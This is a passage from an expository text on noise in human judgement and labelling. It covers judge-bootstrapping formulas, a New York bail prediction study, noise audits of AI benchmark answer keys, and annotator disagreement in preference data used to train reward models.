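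*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analyses only tasks that resemble real decisions. In this field, bootstrapping means replacing judges with formulas fitted to their own judgements. The formulas were more accurate than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The average gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the experts' range of plausible values, from −0.07 to 0.10, includes zero. The formulas were 0.08 less accurate than the insurance agency managers whom Roose and Doherty studied in 1976, which suggests that the managers knew something about job candidates that the equations did not capture.

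A formula fitted to an expert therefore tends to match the expert or do slightly better. A further experiment suggests that the particular weights hardly matter. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used records of 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a sum of the seven ratings using random positive weights, and compared both the sum and the psychologists' overall rating with how supervisors later rated the person's work. They repeated this with 10,000 sets of weights.

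| Correlation with later job performance | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, the same for every candidate | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The random weights beat the psychologists in 77 percent of the runs at Company A and in every run at Company B. At Company B the psychologists did about as well as a procedure that changes the weights for every candidate. Dawes (1972) had already argued, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, that random linear models were better than real judges.

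Random weights work because all seven qualities count in a candidate's favour and tend to occur together. If every pair of ratings correlates at 0.3, a typical set of random weights produces totals that correlate at about 0.96 with a plain sum, so almost any fixed set of positive weights ranks the candidates in nearly the same order.

Between 23 and 30 psychologists contributed to each set of ratings, so the low correlations partly reflect level noise and stable differences between the psychologists. The experiment therefore does not show that each psychologist was erratic. The formula still depended on the psychologists, who supplied the seven ratings it added up.

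### What a model learns from noisy labels

A modern machine-learning model differs from Goldberg's formulas in that it can reproduce complicated habits as well as simple weights. It still reduces several conflicting labels to one answer. Suppose the labels for a case are y₁ to yₙ, and the model predicts m. The average squared difference between m and the labels equals

variance of the labels + (m − average of the labels)²

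The model's prediction m can't change the variance of the labels, so the squared error is smallest when m is the average label. For yes-or-no labels, that average is the share of yeses.

The surveyors from the first section, whose repairs cost 10 and 20, illustrate what this average keeps. Suppose the firm trains a model on many estimates like those in the table.

| Who supplied the labels | What the model learns | Mean squared error against true costs | Mean squared error against the labels |
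|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 14 and 22 | 10 | 1 |
| B alone | 9 and 23 | 5 | 1 |
| C alone | 10 and 18 | 2 | 1 |
| All three, equally | 11 and 21 | 1 | 5.67 |
| A on small repairs, C on large | 14 and 18 | 10 | 1 |

A's estimates have a mean squared error of 11, while the model trained on A has an error of 10. The difference is the occasion variance. Training on B likewise reduces the error from 6 to 5, and training on C reduces it from 3 to 2. This is a simple case of Goldberg's result. Each model removes its surveyor's occasion noise but keeps everything else, including A's tendency to overprice.

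The model trained on all three surveyors has an error of 1, which is the squared bias. A's high level cancels C's low one, and the smaller, opposite deviations of A and C offset B's odd treatment of small and large jobs. More labels from these three would not remove the remaining error, because they all share it.

In the last row, A handled every small repair and C every large one. Both surveyors think that the large repair costs 8 more than the small one, but the model learns a difference of only 4 because A's estimates are higher than C's. If the firm had swapped the two surveyors, the model would have learned 10 and 22, with an error of 2. Without the bills, the firm can't tell which of these two models it has.

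The last column shows the risk of testing a model against labels from the people who trained it. The most accurate model has by far the worst score because it disagrees with each surveyor some of the time, while the models that copied a single surveyor score five times better.

Occasion noise therefore increases the amount of data a model needs, because it makes individual labels less reliable but averages out over many of them. Stable differences between judges also average out if many judges label every kind of case, but they become bias if there are few judges or if different judges label different kinds of case. The model fully learns any bias that all the judges share. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, two founders of generalizability theory, recognised most of this in 1965. In a passage that Goldberg quotes, they wrote that predicted decisions correct for a judge's fluctuations and,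 with several judges, for their idiosyncrasies, but reproduce any misconception the judges have in common.

The rule affects how a firm should spend a labelling budget. Suppose the firm can afford twelve estimates of each repair and draws its surveyors from a large staff with the variances in the table: a squared bias of 1, lasting differences of 4.67 (level plus stable pattern) and occasion noise of 1.

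| Labels for each repair | Expected mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One surveyor, twelve times | 1 + 4.67 + 1/12 = 5.75 |
| Three surveyors, four times each | 1 + 4.67/3 + 1/12 = 2.64 |
| Twelve surveyors, once each | 1 + 4.67/12 + 1/12 = 1.47 |

Occasion noise contributes the same twelfth in every row. Any other improvement the firm can make has to come from hiring more surveyors. The first design is still useful because repeated labels are the only way to measure occasion noise.

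Real archives often resemble the surveyors' last row. The Atlanta immigration court, for example, granted a far smaller share of Chinese asylum claims than the Orlando court. A model trained on those rulings with the applicant's address as an input would learn to treat living in Atlanta as evidence against persecution in China. Random assignment of cases within a courthouse prevents this kind of error among the judges there, but applicants don't choose a courthouse at random. If a judge had moved between the two cities, as the severe judge moved from New York to Miami, a model given each judge's identity could begin to separate the judge's effect from the city's.

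Even occasion noise can become bias if it correlates with a feature of the cases. Israeli prisoners without lawyers tended to appear later in a session, when parole was less likely for everyone. A model trained on those rulings without hearing times would predict refusal more often for prisoners without lawyers, partly because their hearings came later.

The melanoma labels that Haggenmüller and colleagues released in 2025 have a milder version of this problem. A diagnostic AI trained on them would learn the panel's view of clear lesions, but only its most experienced member's view of lesions on which the eight specialists reached no majority. Training the AI on all eight diagnoses could teach it the panel's disagreement instead, so that it would predict a 50 percent chance of melanoma for a lesion that split the panel four to four.

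### Bail decisions in New York

When the outcome can be checked, a model can be trained on what happened instead of on what the judges thought. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) used the same set of cases to train one model on outcomes and another on the judges' decisions.

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, the judge must consider only the risk that the defendant will not come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues had records of such decisions for 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date.

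The researchers trained a model on the released defendants in a sample of 443,751 cases. The model combined many small decision trees, each added to correct the errors of the previous ones. It used the current charge, criminal record and age to predict the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. The researchers then tested it on 110,938 other cases. Among the 1 percent of defendants it rated riskiest, it predicted that 62.6 percent would fail to appear. Judges had released almost half of this group, and 56.3 percent of those released did fail to appear.

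Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court that releases defendants in order of predicted risk. If it jailed as many people as the judges, it would have 24.7 percent fewer missed court dates. If it allowed as many missed dates as the judges did, it could cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 percent. In a second data set, covering 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, the model could have cut missed dates and new arrests by 18.8 percent or the number of people in jail by 24.5 percent.

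### Defendants whose outcomes nobody saw

The simulation releases some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. These missing outcomes can make a model's predictions badly wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a judge who can see gang tattoos, which the records omit, and who never releases a young defendant with one. Suppose that 40 of 100 young defendants have the tattoo and a 60 percent risk of missing court, while the other 60 have a 10 percent risk. The records show outcomes only for the 60 without tattoos, so the model predicts a 10 percent risk for young defendants. If a court releases all 100, 30 miss their court date.

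In their main simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues assigned each jailed defendant the outcome of released defendants with similar records, the step that the tattoo example undermines. They also checked the result in two other ways.

One check used differences in leniency between judges, who saw similar defendants because cases were assigned more or less at random within a courthouse. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the model choose some of them to jail. They then compared the results with those of stricter judges. The second most lenient fifth jailed another 6.6 percent of defendants and had 9.9 percent fewer missed court dates. The model could have matched that reduction by jailing another 2.8 percent, or achieved a 20.1 percent reduction by jailing another 6.6 percent. Because the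 model only adds people to those jailed, the comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes. It does assume that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting risks that the records omit.

The other check assumed the worst case, that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. Under that assumption, the simulated court would keep 58 percent of its reduction in missed dates and 44 percent of its reduction in jailing, leaving gains of about 14 and 19 percent. The data therefore support the direction of the result more firmly than its size.

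The judges may also have had aims that the model ignored. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a court using the model would also have had fewer arrests for violent crime, and that they could keep the racial composition of the jail the same as under the judges with almost no loss in performance. They do not extend the argument to sentencing, where retribution and deterrence matter as well as prediction, so a model that predicted new offences better than judges would not necessarily choose better sentences.

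Missing outcomes complicate other questions about these tools. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) presents a method for measuring discrimination by bail algorithms when outcomes are missing. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents one for testing whether judges who overrule an algorithm add useful knowledge or bring back their own mistakes.

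### A model of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a judge would release each defendant, using the same recorded facts. They then simulated a court that releases defendants in order, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to release. In effect, this was Goldberg's experiment with bail judges in place of clinicians. The model of the judges outperformed the judges "by a wide margin".

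Judges see things that the records leave out, such as the defendant's clothes and demeanour. If they used this information well, a model without it should do worse than they do. From evidence they call suggestive, Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever moves a judge away from the predicted decision, whether a mood or a striking detail of the case, mostly adds noise. The comparison again depends on estimated outcomes for people whom the judges jailed.

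It also does not show which kind of noise the model removed. Goldberg fitted one formula to each clinician, so the differences between clinicians remained. The New York model learned from all the judges together, so it also averaged out their differences in strictness and habit. Stricter judges did not release more people than lenient ones at any level of predicted risk, which suggests that the judges had no large, stable differences in how they ranked defendants on the recorded facts. They could still have differed consistently in how they reacted to a defendant's manner.

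The model of the judges, trained on their decisions, also learns the mistakes they share. Among the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk, it gave some a high chance of jail and others a low one, and the judges' actual decisions matched those predictions. The judges were treating some high-risk people as low-risk in a way that was predictable from the file. Averaging the decisions can't remove such a mistake. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a later study in which the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

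A model trained on outcomes can correct such mistakes if the outcomes are available. In 2026, Turtel and colleagues trained AI forecasters on events that had already happened, and most of the forecasters' improvement came from lower bias. A model trained on other forecasters' opinions could have reduced its bias only by imitating forecasters who were less biased than it was.

### One error everywhere

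A common objection to replacing judges with a model is that a model without noise makes the same mistake in every case. Suppose a firm's surveyors are right on average but have the system noise of 2.38 from the first section, and a model is always 1 too high. The model's mean squared error is 1 and the surveyors' is 5.67, so clients get more accurate estimates from the model. Over 100 repairs, however, the surveyors' errors mostly cancel and the firm's total budget is off by about 24, while the model's errors add up to 100. Whether the model is an improvement depends on whether the loss comes from the error for each client or the error in the total.

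Customers can also lose when lenders share a model. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants, and their errors are independent, one good applicant in a thousand gets no loan from any of them. If all three use the same model, with the same 10 percent error rate, one in ten gets no loan, because the other lenders repeat the first one's mistake.

The objection is strongest against a model trained on only a few people. A model trained on surveyor A would charge every client of the firm A's high prices, whereas only a third of them used to deal with A. A model trained on the whole staff adds no error beyond those the staff already shared, so the firm's total is, on average, no further from the truth than before. The risk grows when many organisations buy the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reported in 2026 that AI and human forecasting errors are similar, which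 suggests that even models from different companies could share mistakes, because they learned from much the same human writing.

A uniform error is at least easier to find and correct than a scattered one. Kleinberg and colleagues could adjust the racial composition of their simulated jail by changing one rule, whereas a court would have to persuade each judge separately. But finding the error requires outcomes, and a model that makes all the decisions also determines which outcomes can be observed. If it wrongly rates a certain kind of defendant as too dangerous to release, all of them are detained, and there is no evidence of how they would have behaved if released.

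The judges' decisions were noisy, with the most lenient fifth releasing 82.9 percent of defendants and the strictest about 61 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues could measure what strict judges got wrong only because lenient judges had released similar people. A court that moved to a single rule would remove the unfairness of treating similar defendants differently, but it would also lose this evidence. It could keep some of the evidence by releasing a small random share of the defendants just above the threshold for jail. This would deliberately add back a small, known amount of noise, and some defendants would be released by chance.

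## The answer keys of two common-sense tests for AI

The New York bail model could be checked against missed court dates, but most tests of language models have no such outcome to check against. Instead, a program compares the model's answers with a key that people wrote, usually with a single label per question. If other people would have labelled the questions differently, some of the noise in the labels ends up in the model's score.

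Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured the noise in two such answer keys in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. Both tests cover common sense, such as knowing that nobody needs nine days to put up a small tent. One would expect little noise, since every annotator has the necessary expertise.

### Six colleagues and 244 crowd workers

The first test, TG-CSR, covers a holiday abroad, a camping trip, bad weather and a dental cleaning. Six annotators, three PhD students and three researchers on the study, labelled 2,379 prompts. About half were multiple-choice prompts, where the annotators rated each possible answer from 1 (bad fit) to 4 (very good fit). The rest presented nearly all the same content as true-or-false statements. Kejriwal and colleagues then converted ratings of 1 and 2 to 0, and ratings of 3 and 4 to 1. The annotators finished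 each batch of 224 to 340 prompts in 15 to 35 minutes, spending between three and nine seconds on each prompt.

The second test, ComVE, consists of sentence pairs such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", and an AI system has to pick the more plausible one. Its published key gives one answer per sentence, with little information about who chose it. Kejriwal and colleagues had 2,000 of the sentences labelled again by 244 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Five workers labelled each sentence. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, one dissented on 497, and they split three to two on 254.

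When five workers split four to one on a sentence, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, and when they split three to two, six do. By this count, two workers who judged the same sentence disagreed 17.6 percent of the time.

That rate probably overstates the noise in the test itself. The workers marked one sentence at a time as plausible or implausible, whereas the test asks for the better of two. They disagreed about "a dog plays volleyball", for example, but they might all have chosen it over a less plausible sentence.

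### What the formulas measure

Kejriwal and colleagues arrange the labels in a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each annotator and a column for each prompt. They split the variance of the whole grid into three parts:

total variance = level noise² + pattern noise² + residual

Level noise is the standard deviation of the annotators' averages, as it was for the surveyors. The paper's original measure of pattern noise is the standard deviation of the prompts' average labels. The problem is that this is large whenever a test contains both true and false statements. If 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and everyone agrees about all of them, it is 0.49. In the 1979 sentencing survey, the same quantity measured differences between cases, which are not noise.

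Kejriwal and colleagues recognise this problem and add a modified measure. They take the standard deviation of the labels within each prompt, then the standard deviation of those numbers across prompts. This measures how much disagreement varies between prompts, not how much disagreement there is. It is zero when everyone agrees, as it should be, but it is also zero when every prompt splits three to two, because every prompt then has the same standard deviation, 0.49.

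A test with two annotators and four prompts shows where the disagreement goes.

| A's labels | B's labels | Original measure | Modified measure | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Level noise is zero in every row because both annotators say yes to half of the prompts. In the last row, both pattern measures are also zero, even though the annotators disagree on every prompt. Only the residual, which is the interaction between judge and case, rises steadily with disagreement. The same quantity gave the figure of 3.5 years of pattern noise among the federal judges.

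The residual always contains the judge-by-case disagreement, although the paper mentions uniform disagreement as an extreme case in which the residual would dominate. The paper also describes the residual as roughly equal to level noise, but it reports the residual as a variance and level noise as a standard deviation. Taking the square root of the residual puts the two on the same scale and gives pattern noise in the sense used for the surveyors.

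| Theme | Level noise, multiple choice | Pattern noise, multiple choice | Level noise, true/false | Pattern noise, true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday abroad | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Camping | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Bad weather | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Dental cleaning | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The paper's main conclusion, that pattern noise is much larger than level noise, still holds after the correction. Pattern noise makes up at least 93 percent of the system noise variance in seven of the eight sets, and 64 percent in the multiple-choice set on bad weather. The paper's estimate of system noise, 0.33 to 0.36, is too high because it adds the modified measure to a residual that already contains the disagreement. Without that double counting, system noise is between 0.25 and 0.28. After a small adjustment for having only six annotators, this means two of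 them would disagree on 15 to 19 percent of prompts, about as often as the crowd workers did.

Level noise was lower with true-or-false statements on three of the four themes. Kejriwal and colleagues attribute this to the simpler scale. Part of the reason may be that a rating of 2 meant "not sure" and counted as a no, so an annotator who was often unsure would look strict. Only the bad-weather theme had a large drop, from 0.16 to 0.05, and one of the six annotators could have caused it alone.

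### Slips and contested sentences

No crowd worker saw the same sentence twice, so the pattern noise in ComVE mixes stable pattern noise with occasion noise in unknown proportions. The level noise is also hard to interpret, because workers chose how many sentences to label, 41 on average, and labelled different ones. If half of the sentences are plausible, the formula for chance variation in asylum judges' grant rates gives a standard deviation of 0.08 in the share of sentences that identical workers with 41 labels each would call plausible.

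Kejriwal and colleagues found that level noise fell below 0.05 when they kept only workers with many labels. Chance would produce much the same fall, since the level noise expected from chance alone is 0.05 at 100 labels per worker. The result is therefore weak evidence that busier workers are more consistent.

The five-way splits are more informative. If every sentence had an obvious answer and workers missed it through random slips, a slip rate of 9.7 percent would produce the observed amount of disagreement but distribute it differently.

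| Split among five workers | Expected from random slips | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 1,199 | 1,249 |
| Four to one | 647 | 497 |
| Three to two | 154 | 254 |

There are about 100 more three-to-two splits than slips would produce, and also more unanimous sentences. Careless workers can't explain this, because their mistakes would be spread over all the sentences they judged. Some sentences must divide people more than others. Still, many of the lone dissents could be wrong clicks.

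### What the noise does to scores

To measure how noise affects human accuracy, Kejriwal and colleagues compared each TG-CSR annotator's answers with the majority answers of the other five. Accuracy was typically above 85 percent. They report that noise can change estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent, citing confidence intervals that extend three to five points either side of each score.

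Those intervals come mostly from the number of prompts. With 300 prompts and an accuracy of 88 percent, the usual formula gives 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12/300), or plus or minus 3.7 points. It would give the same interval for a flawless key at the same accuracy. Noise in the labels does explain why people score 88 percent, rather than 100, on questions about camping.

The researchers also tested ChatGPT, now a historical model, on 100 ComVE sentences from each kind of split. They scored its answers against the majority of the five workers and against the answer key released with the test.

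| Split among the workers | ChatGPT's accuracy against the workers' majority | Accuracy against the released key |
|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 95% | 95% |
| Four to one | 90% | 86% |
| Three to two | 70% | 76% |

Changing the key moved ChatGPT's score by four points in one group of sentences and by six points in the opposite direction in another, which is the source of the paper's figure of more than 4 percent. Weighted by how common each kind of split is among the 2,000 sentences, ChatGPT's score is 90.6 percent against the workers' answers and 90.4 percent against the released key, so the choice of key made almost no difference to its overall result. The choice would matter when comparing two models that differ mainly on the contested sentences.

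### The ceiling on measured agreement

Noise in an answer key limits how high any system can score. On the ComVE sentences, a system that always gave the majority answer would match a randomly chosen worker's label 90 percent of the time, because all five workers agreed on some sentences but only three of five agreed on others. No system could score higher against a key with one worker's label per sentence unless it had information about which worker wrote each label.

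*TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for detecting when a caller on a Tamil phone line has finished speaking, estimates that its labels are about 97.1 percent accurate. A model scoring well above that would be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The estimate rests on 197 clips checked by one listener, three of whose verdicts turned out to be wrong. The best model scored 86.13 percent, far below the estimated accuracy of the labels.

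For averages and correlations, the limit depends on reliability, which classical test theory defines as the share of the variance in measured values that comes from real differences. If errors are unrelated to the true values, the correlation between true and measured values is the square root of the reliability. Even someone who gave the true value every time could not be expected to score a higher correlation with the measurements.

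Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show how low this limit can be. They used a survey in which American workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale. To find out how reliable an occupation's average rating is, they split its raters at random into two halves and correlated the halves' averages across occupations. Over 200 such splits, the median correlation was 0.049. Each half has only half of the ratings, so a standard formula adjusts for the full number:

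reliability = 2r/(1 + r) = 0.098/1.049 = 0.093

One AI judge reached a correlation of 0.25 with these occupational averages, most of the way to the maximum of about 0.30 (the square root of 0.093).

Lyu and Thompson call this "assumption-dependent context" and warn against applying it as a universal ceiling, since it holds only if the errors meet the theory's assumptions. The correlation of 0.049 is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which would put the ceiling anywhere between 0.14 and 0.40. The median occupation had only two task instances, so the two halves could disagree because they contained different tasks as well as different raters. Separating these causes would require repeated ratings of the same answer, but each answer had only one. When the researchers pooled occupations into job families, reliability rose to 0.73, as expected when each average includes many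 more ratings.

The ceiling can explain why an AI judge's ratings correlate weakly with the workers' ratings, but not why the judge rates everything too low. Random errors in the workers' ratings weaken correlations but do not shift the average.

### Wrong keys in tests written by experts

Common-sense keys are noisy because people read everyday sentences differently. Tests written by specialists, with answers that can be derived, can also have problems. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. Outside specialists reviewed each question, several AI models tried to solve it eight times, and an internal panel made the final decision. The panel passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain, some because the experts could not agree.

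Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose text or answer had been wrong. Some of the 1,143 repairs corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so fewer than 1,143 answers were wrong.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Yale physicists Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 250 questions from four physics tests on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In 143 cases, the question or its answer key was defective. In one of these, the key gave −√2 because its author had made an arithmetic mistake in the last line, and the model's answer of 2 − √2 was right. In another 95 cases, the marking program rejected a correct answer, for instance because it was written in a different but equivalent form. The model had made a real mistake in the remaining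 12.

On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions. Removing the questions could by itself produce a rise of that size, because a model that scored 47.3 percent and got all 86 wrong would score 82 percent on the rest. The result therefore depends on whether the 86 questions were defective.

This makes the reviewers judges too, and the paper reports their noise. Two reviewers independently classified 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56 of them, or 29 percent. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. In 34 of the 56, the two agreed that the model was not at fault and differed only over whether the test or the marking program was. In the other 22, about 11 percent of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model had failed. The reviewers had also read the model's answer and an AI-written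 preliminary review, either of which could have brought their verdicts closer together.

Another limitation is that these reviewers looked only at answers marked wrong. If the model gave the same wrong answer as the key, its answer would have been marked correct and nobody would have checked it. An audit like this is unlikely to find errors in the key that raised the model's score.

*From Small to Large* (2026) avoided some of these problems in an audit of 612 medical questions, although an AI model did the auditing. The auditor saw none of the tested models' answers. The sample included 60 questions that all twelve models had solved, and a second reviewer had instructions to defend the published key. Of the auditor's 136 initial objections, 125 stood. Dropping those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

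The frequency of such errors varies widely between tests. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit of 15 sets of test questions that removed 5.3 percent of the questions overall, but 0.6 percent from one set and 18.2 percent from another. Everyday questions may be especially prone to unclear wording. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), an automatic screen flagged 18.4 percent of CommonsenseQA, another common-sense test, and only 2.8 percent of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The screen only picks out questions for people to check, so neither figure is an error rate.

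### Disagreement as information

An arithmetic slip in a physics answer key is an error, but it is much less clear that either side is wrong about the volleyball-playing dog. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that much of the disagreement in language data is of the second kind. She uses "human label variation" for plausible differences in labels, which may arise because a text is ambiguous or because several answers are correct, and keeps "error" for things like lapses of attention. There is usually one right answer to whether a picture contains a bird, but often not to whether a comment is toxic.

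Majority voting and deleting contested items both discard information about such differences. Plank asks researchers to publish every annotator's label and to score models against the whole distribution of labels as well as the most common one. Under the distribution score, if 60 percent of people find a sentence plausible, the ideal answer is 60 percent, just as a model trained on conflicting labels does best by learning their average. Kejriwal and colleagues also recommend releasing all the labels. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) applies this idea by testing models separately on items where annotators agreed and items where they did not.

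Keeping every disagreement between annotators would also keep their slips, so slips have to be separated from real differences in judgement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this that closely matches the division of system noise. It distinguishes an annotator's general tendencies (level noise), passing lapses (occasion noise) and stable personal reading of a particular item (stable pattern noise), and treats the last as the annotator's own version of the truth.

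Four annotators decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, and wrote down why. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A typical annotator rejected about 7 percent of their own earlier labels, although with only four people the plausible range runs from 2 to 21 percent. Most of their judgements therefore seem to have lasted. But accepting a label that comes with a written reason is easier than arriving at it again, so the figure probably understates occasion noise.

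Some contested labels may reflect missing facts rather than different points of view. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined doctors' verdicts on AI answers to medical questions. Stable differences between the doctors accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance, and most of the rest was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when information that could have settled the matter was missing, while real medical ambiguity made no difference. Questions that supplied this information would remove some of the disagreement, though its absence explained only about 3 percent of the variance.

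Keeping the distribution of labels also takes more labels than most tests collect. If people are evenly divided about a sentence, five workers will still all agree one time in sixteen, and the sentence will look settled. Otherwise, the share of yeses among the five labels will be 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent instead of the true 50.

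## Human preference ratings used to train language models

Unlike noise in an answer key, which changes a model's score, noise in training labels can change the model itself. Chat assistants learn partly from people's opinions of their answers, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

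### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's crowd workers chatted with a model about anything they liked, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

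The reward model gives each answer a score r, and turns two scores into a prediction with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, A's chance of winning is 50 percent. The gap r(A) − r(B) is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's, so a 90 percent preference for A needs a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the formula's probability for the annotator's choice, and training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. If many annotators compared the same two answers, the best gap would reproduce the share who chose A.

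The predicted preference depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A harsh annotator and a generous one who rank two answers the same way supply the same label, so comparisons remove level noise, as relative ratings of employees do. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators who scored single items from 1 to 5 had averages from 2.30 to 3.65, and gave between 10 and 81 percent of items an extreme score. Annotators who compared pairs agreed more closely with the group's ranking. But the share of comparisons won by option A still ranged from 52.8 to 70.0 percent between annotators, and the share of ties from zero to 25.7 percent.

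### How often annotators agree

Two people who choose between two answers at random agree half of the time. In OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with one another on 72 percent of comparisons between summaries, and researchers agreed with one another on 73 percent. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a second group who had supplied none agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

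Anthropic's crowd workers and researchers agreed only about 63 percent of the time. Anthropic had not selected workers by agreement, hoping that varied data and the combined judgement of many people would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully filtered set. But at one stage about 20 people supplied roughly 80 percent of the data, which is a small group for averaging out each rater's stable habits of judgement.

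OpenAI checked how much its reward models depended on who had labelled the data. It divided its labelers into five groups, trained the models on ratings from four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the fifth group, so most of what they learned carried over to new people.

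Some disagreement between raters comes from the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 61.65 percent of comparisons when one question covered both helpfulness and safety. When they were asked about each separately, agreement rose to 69.00 percent for helpfulness and 66.53 percent for safety. People who see the same strengths and weaknesses in two answers can still prefer different ones if they weigh safety differently, much as the 1979 judges differed in how they weighed fraud against robbery.

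Agreement rates in more recent studies are similar, even among experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. Agreement was lowest on the arts and daily life and highest on law. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports agreement of around 80 percent on legal answers, but from a check of only about 67 of 1,331 pairs (5 percent).

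The research report study treats 71.4 percent as a practical upper limit for any model trained on its labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.68 percent, has closed most of the gap. The limit could be higher. If experts always agreed on 43 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two experts would agree 71.4 percent of the time, and the best possible model would match one expert's label equally often. If every pair instead divided experts 83 to 17, two experts would agree just as often, but a model that always sided with the majority would match one expert's label 83 percent of the time. Both cases also produce the same share of unanimous trios, so three labels per pair can't show which is closer to the truth.

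### The same pair twice

Few preference data sets contain the repeated judgements needed to separate occasion noise from stable differences, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes some. Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair was written with access to facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

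| First judgement | Pairs | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate of self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent. A repeat judgement of "about the same" seems to have counted as a change, which lowers the rate, and the researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed because of the personal facts. Still, these people agreed with themselves no more often than OpenAI's contractors had agreed with one another on ordinary prompts.

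Some judgements are more consistent when repeated. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the original ratings. This is a loose standard, since random ratings would meet it about half of the time, but not every time.

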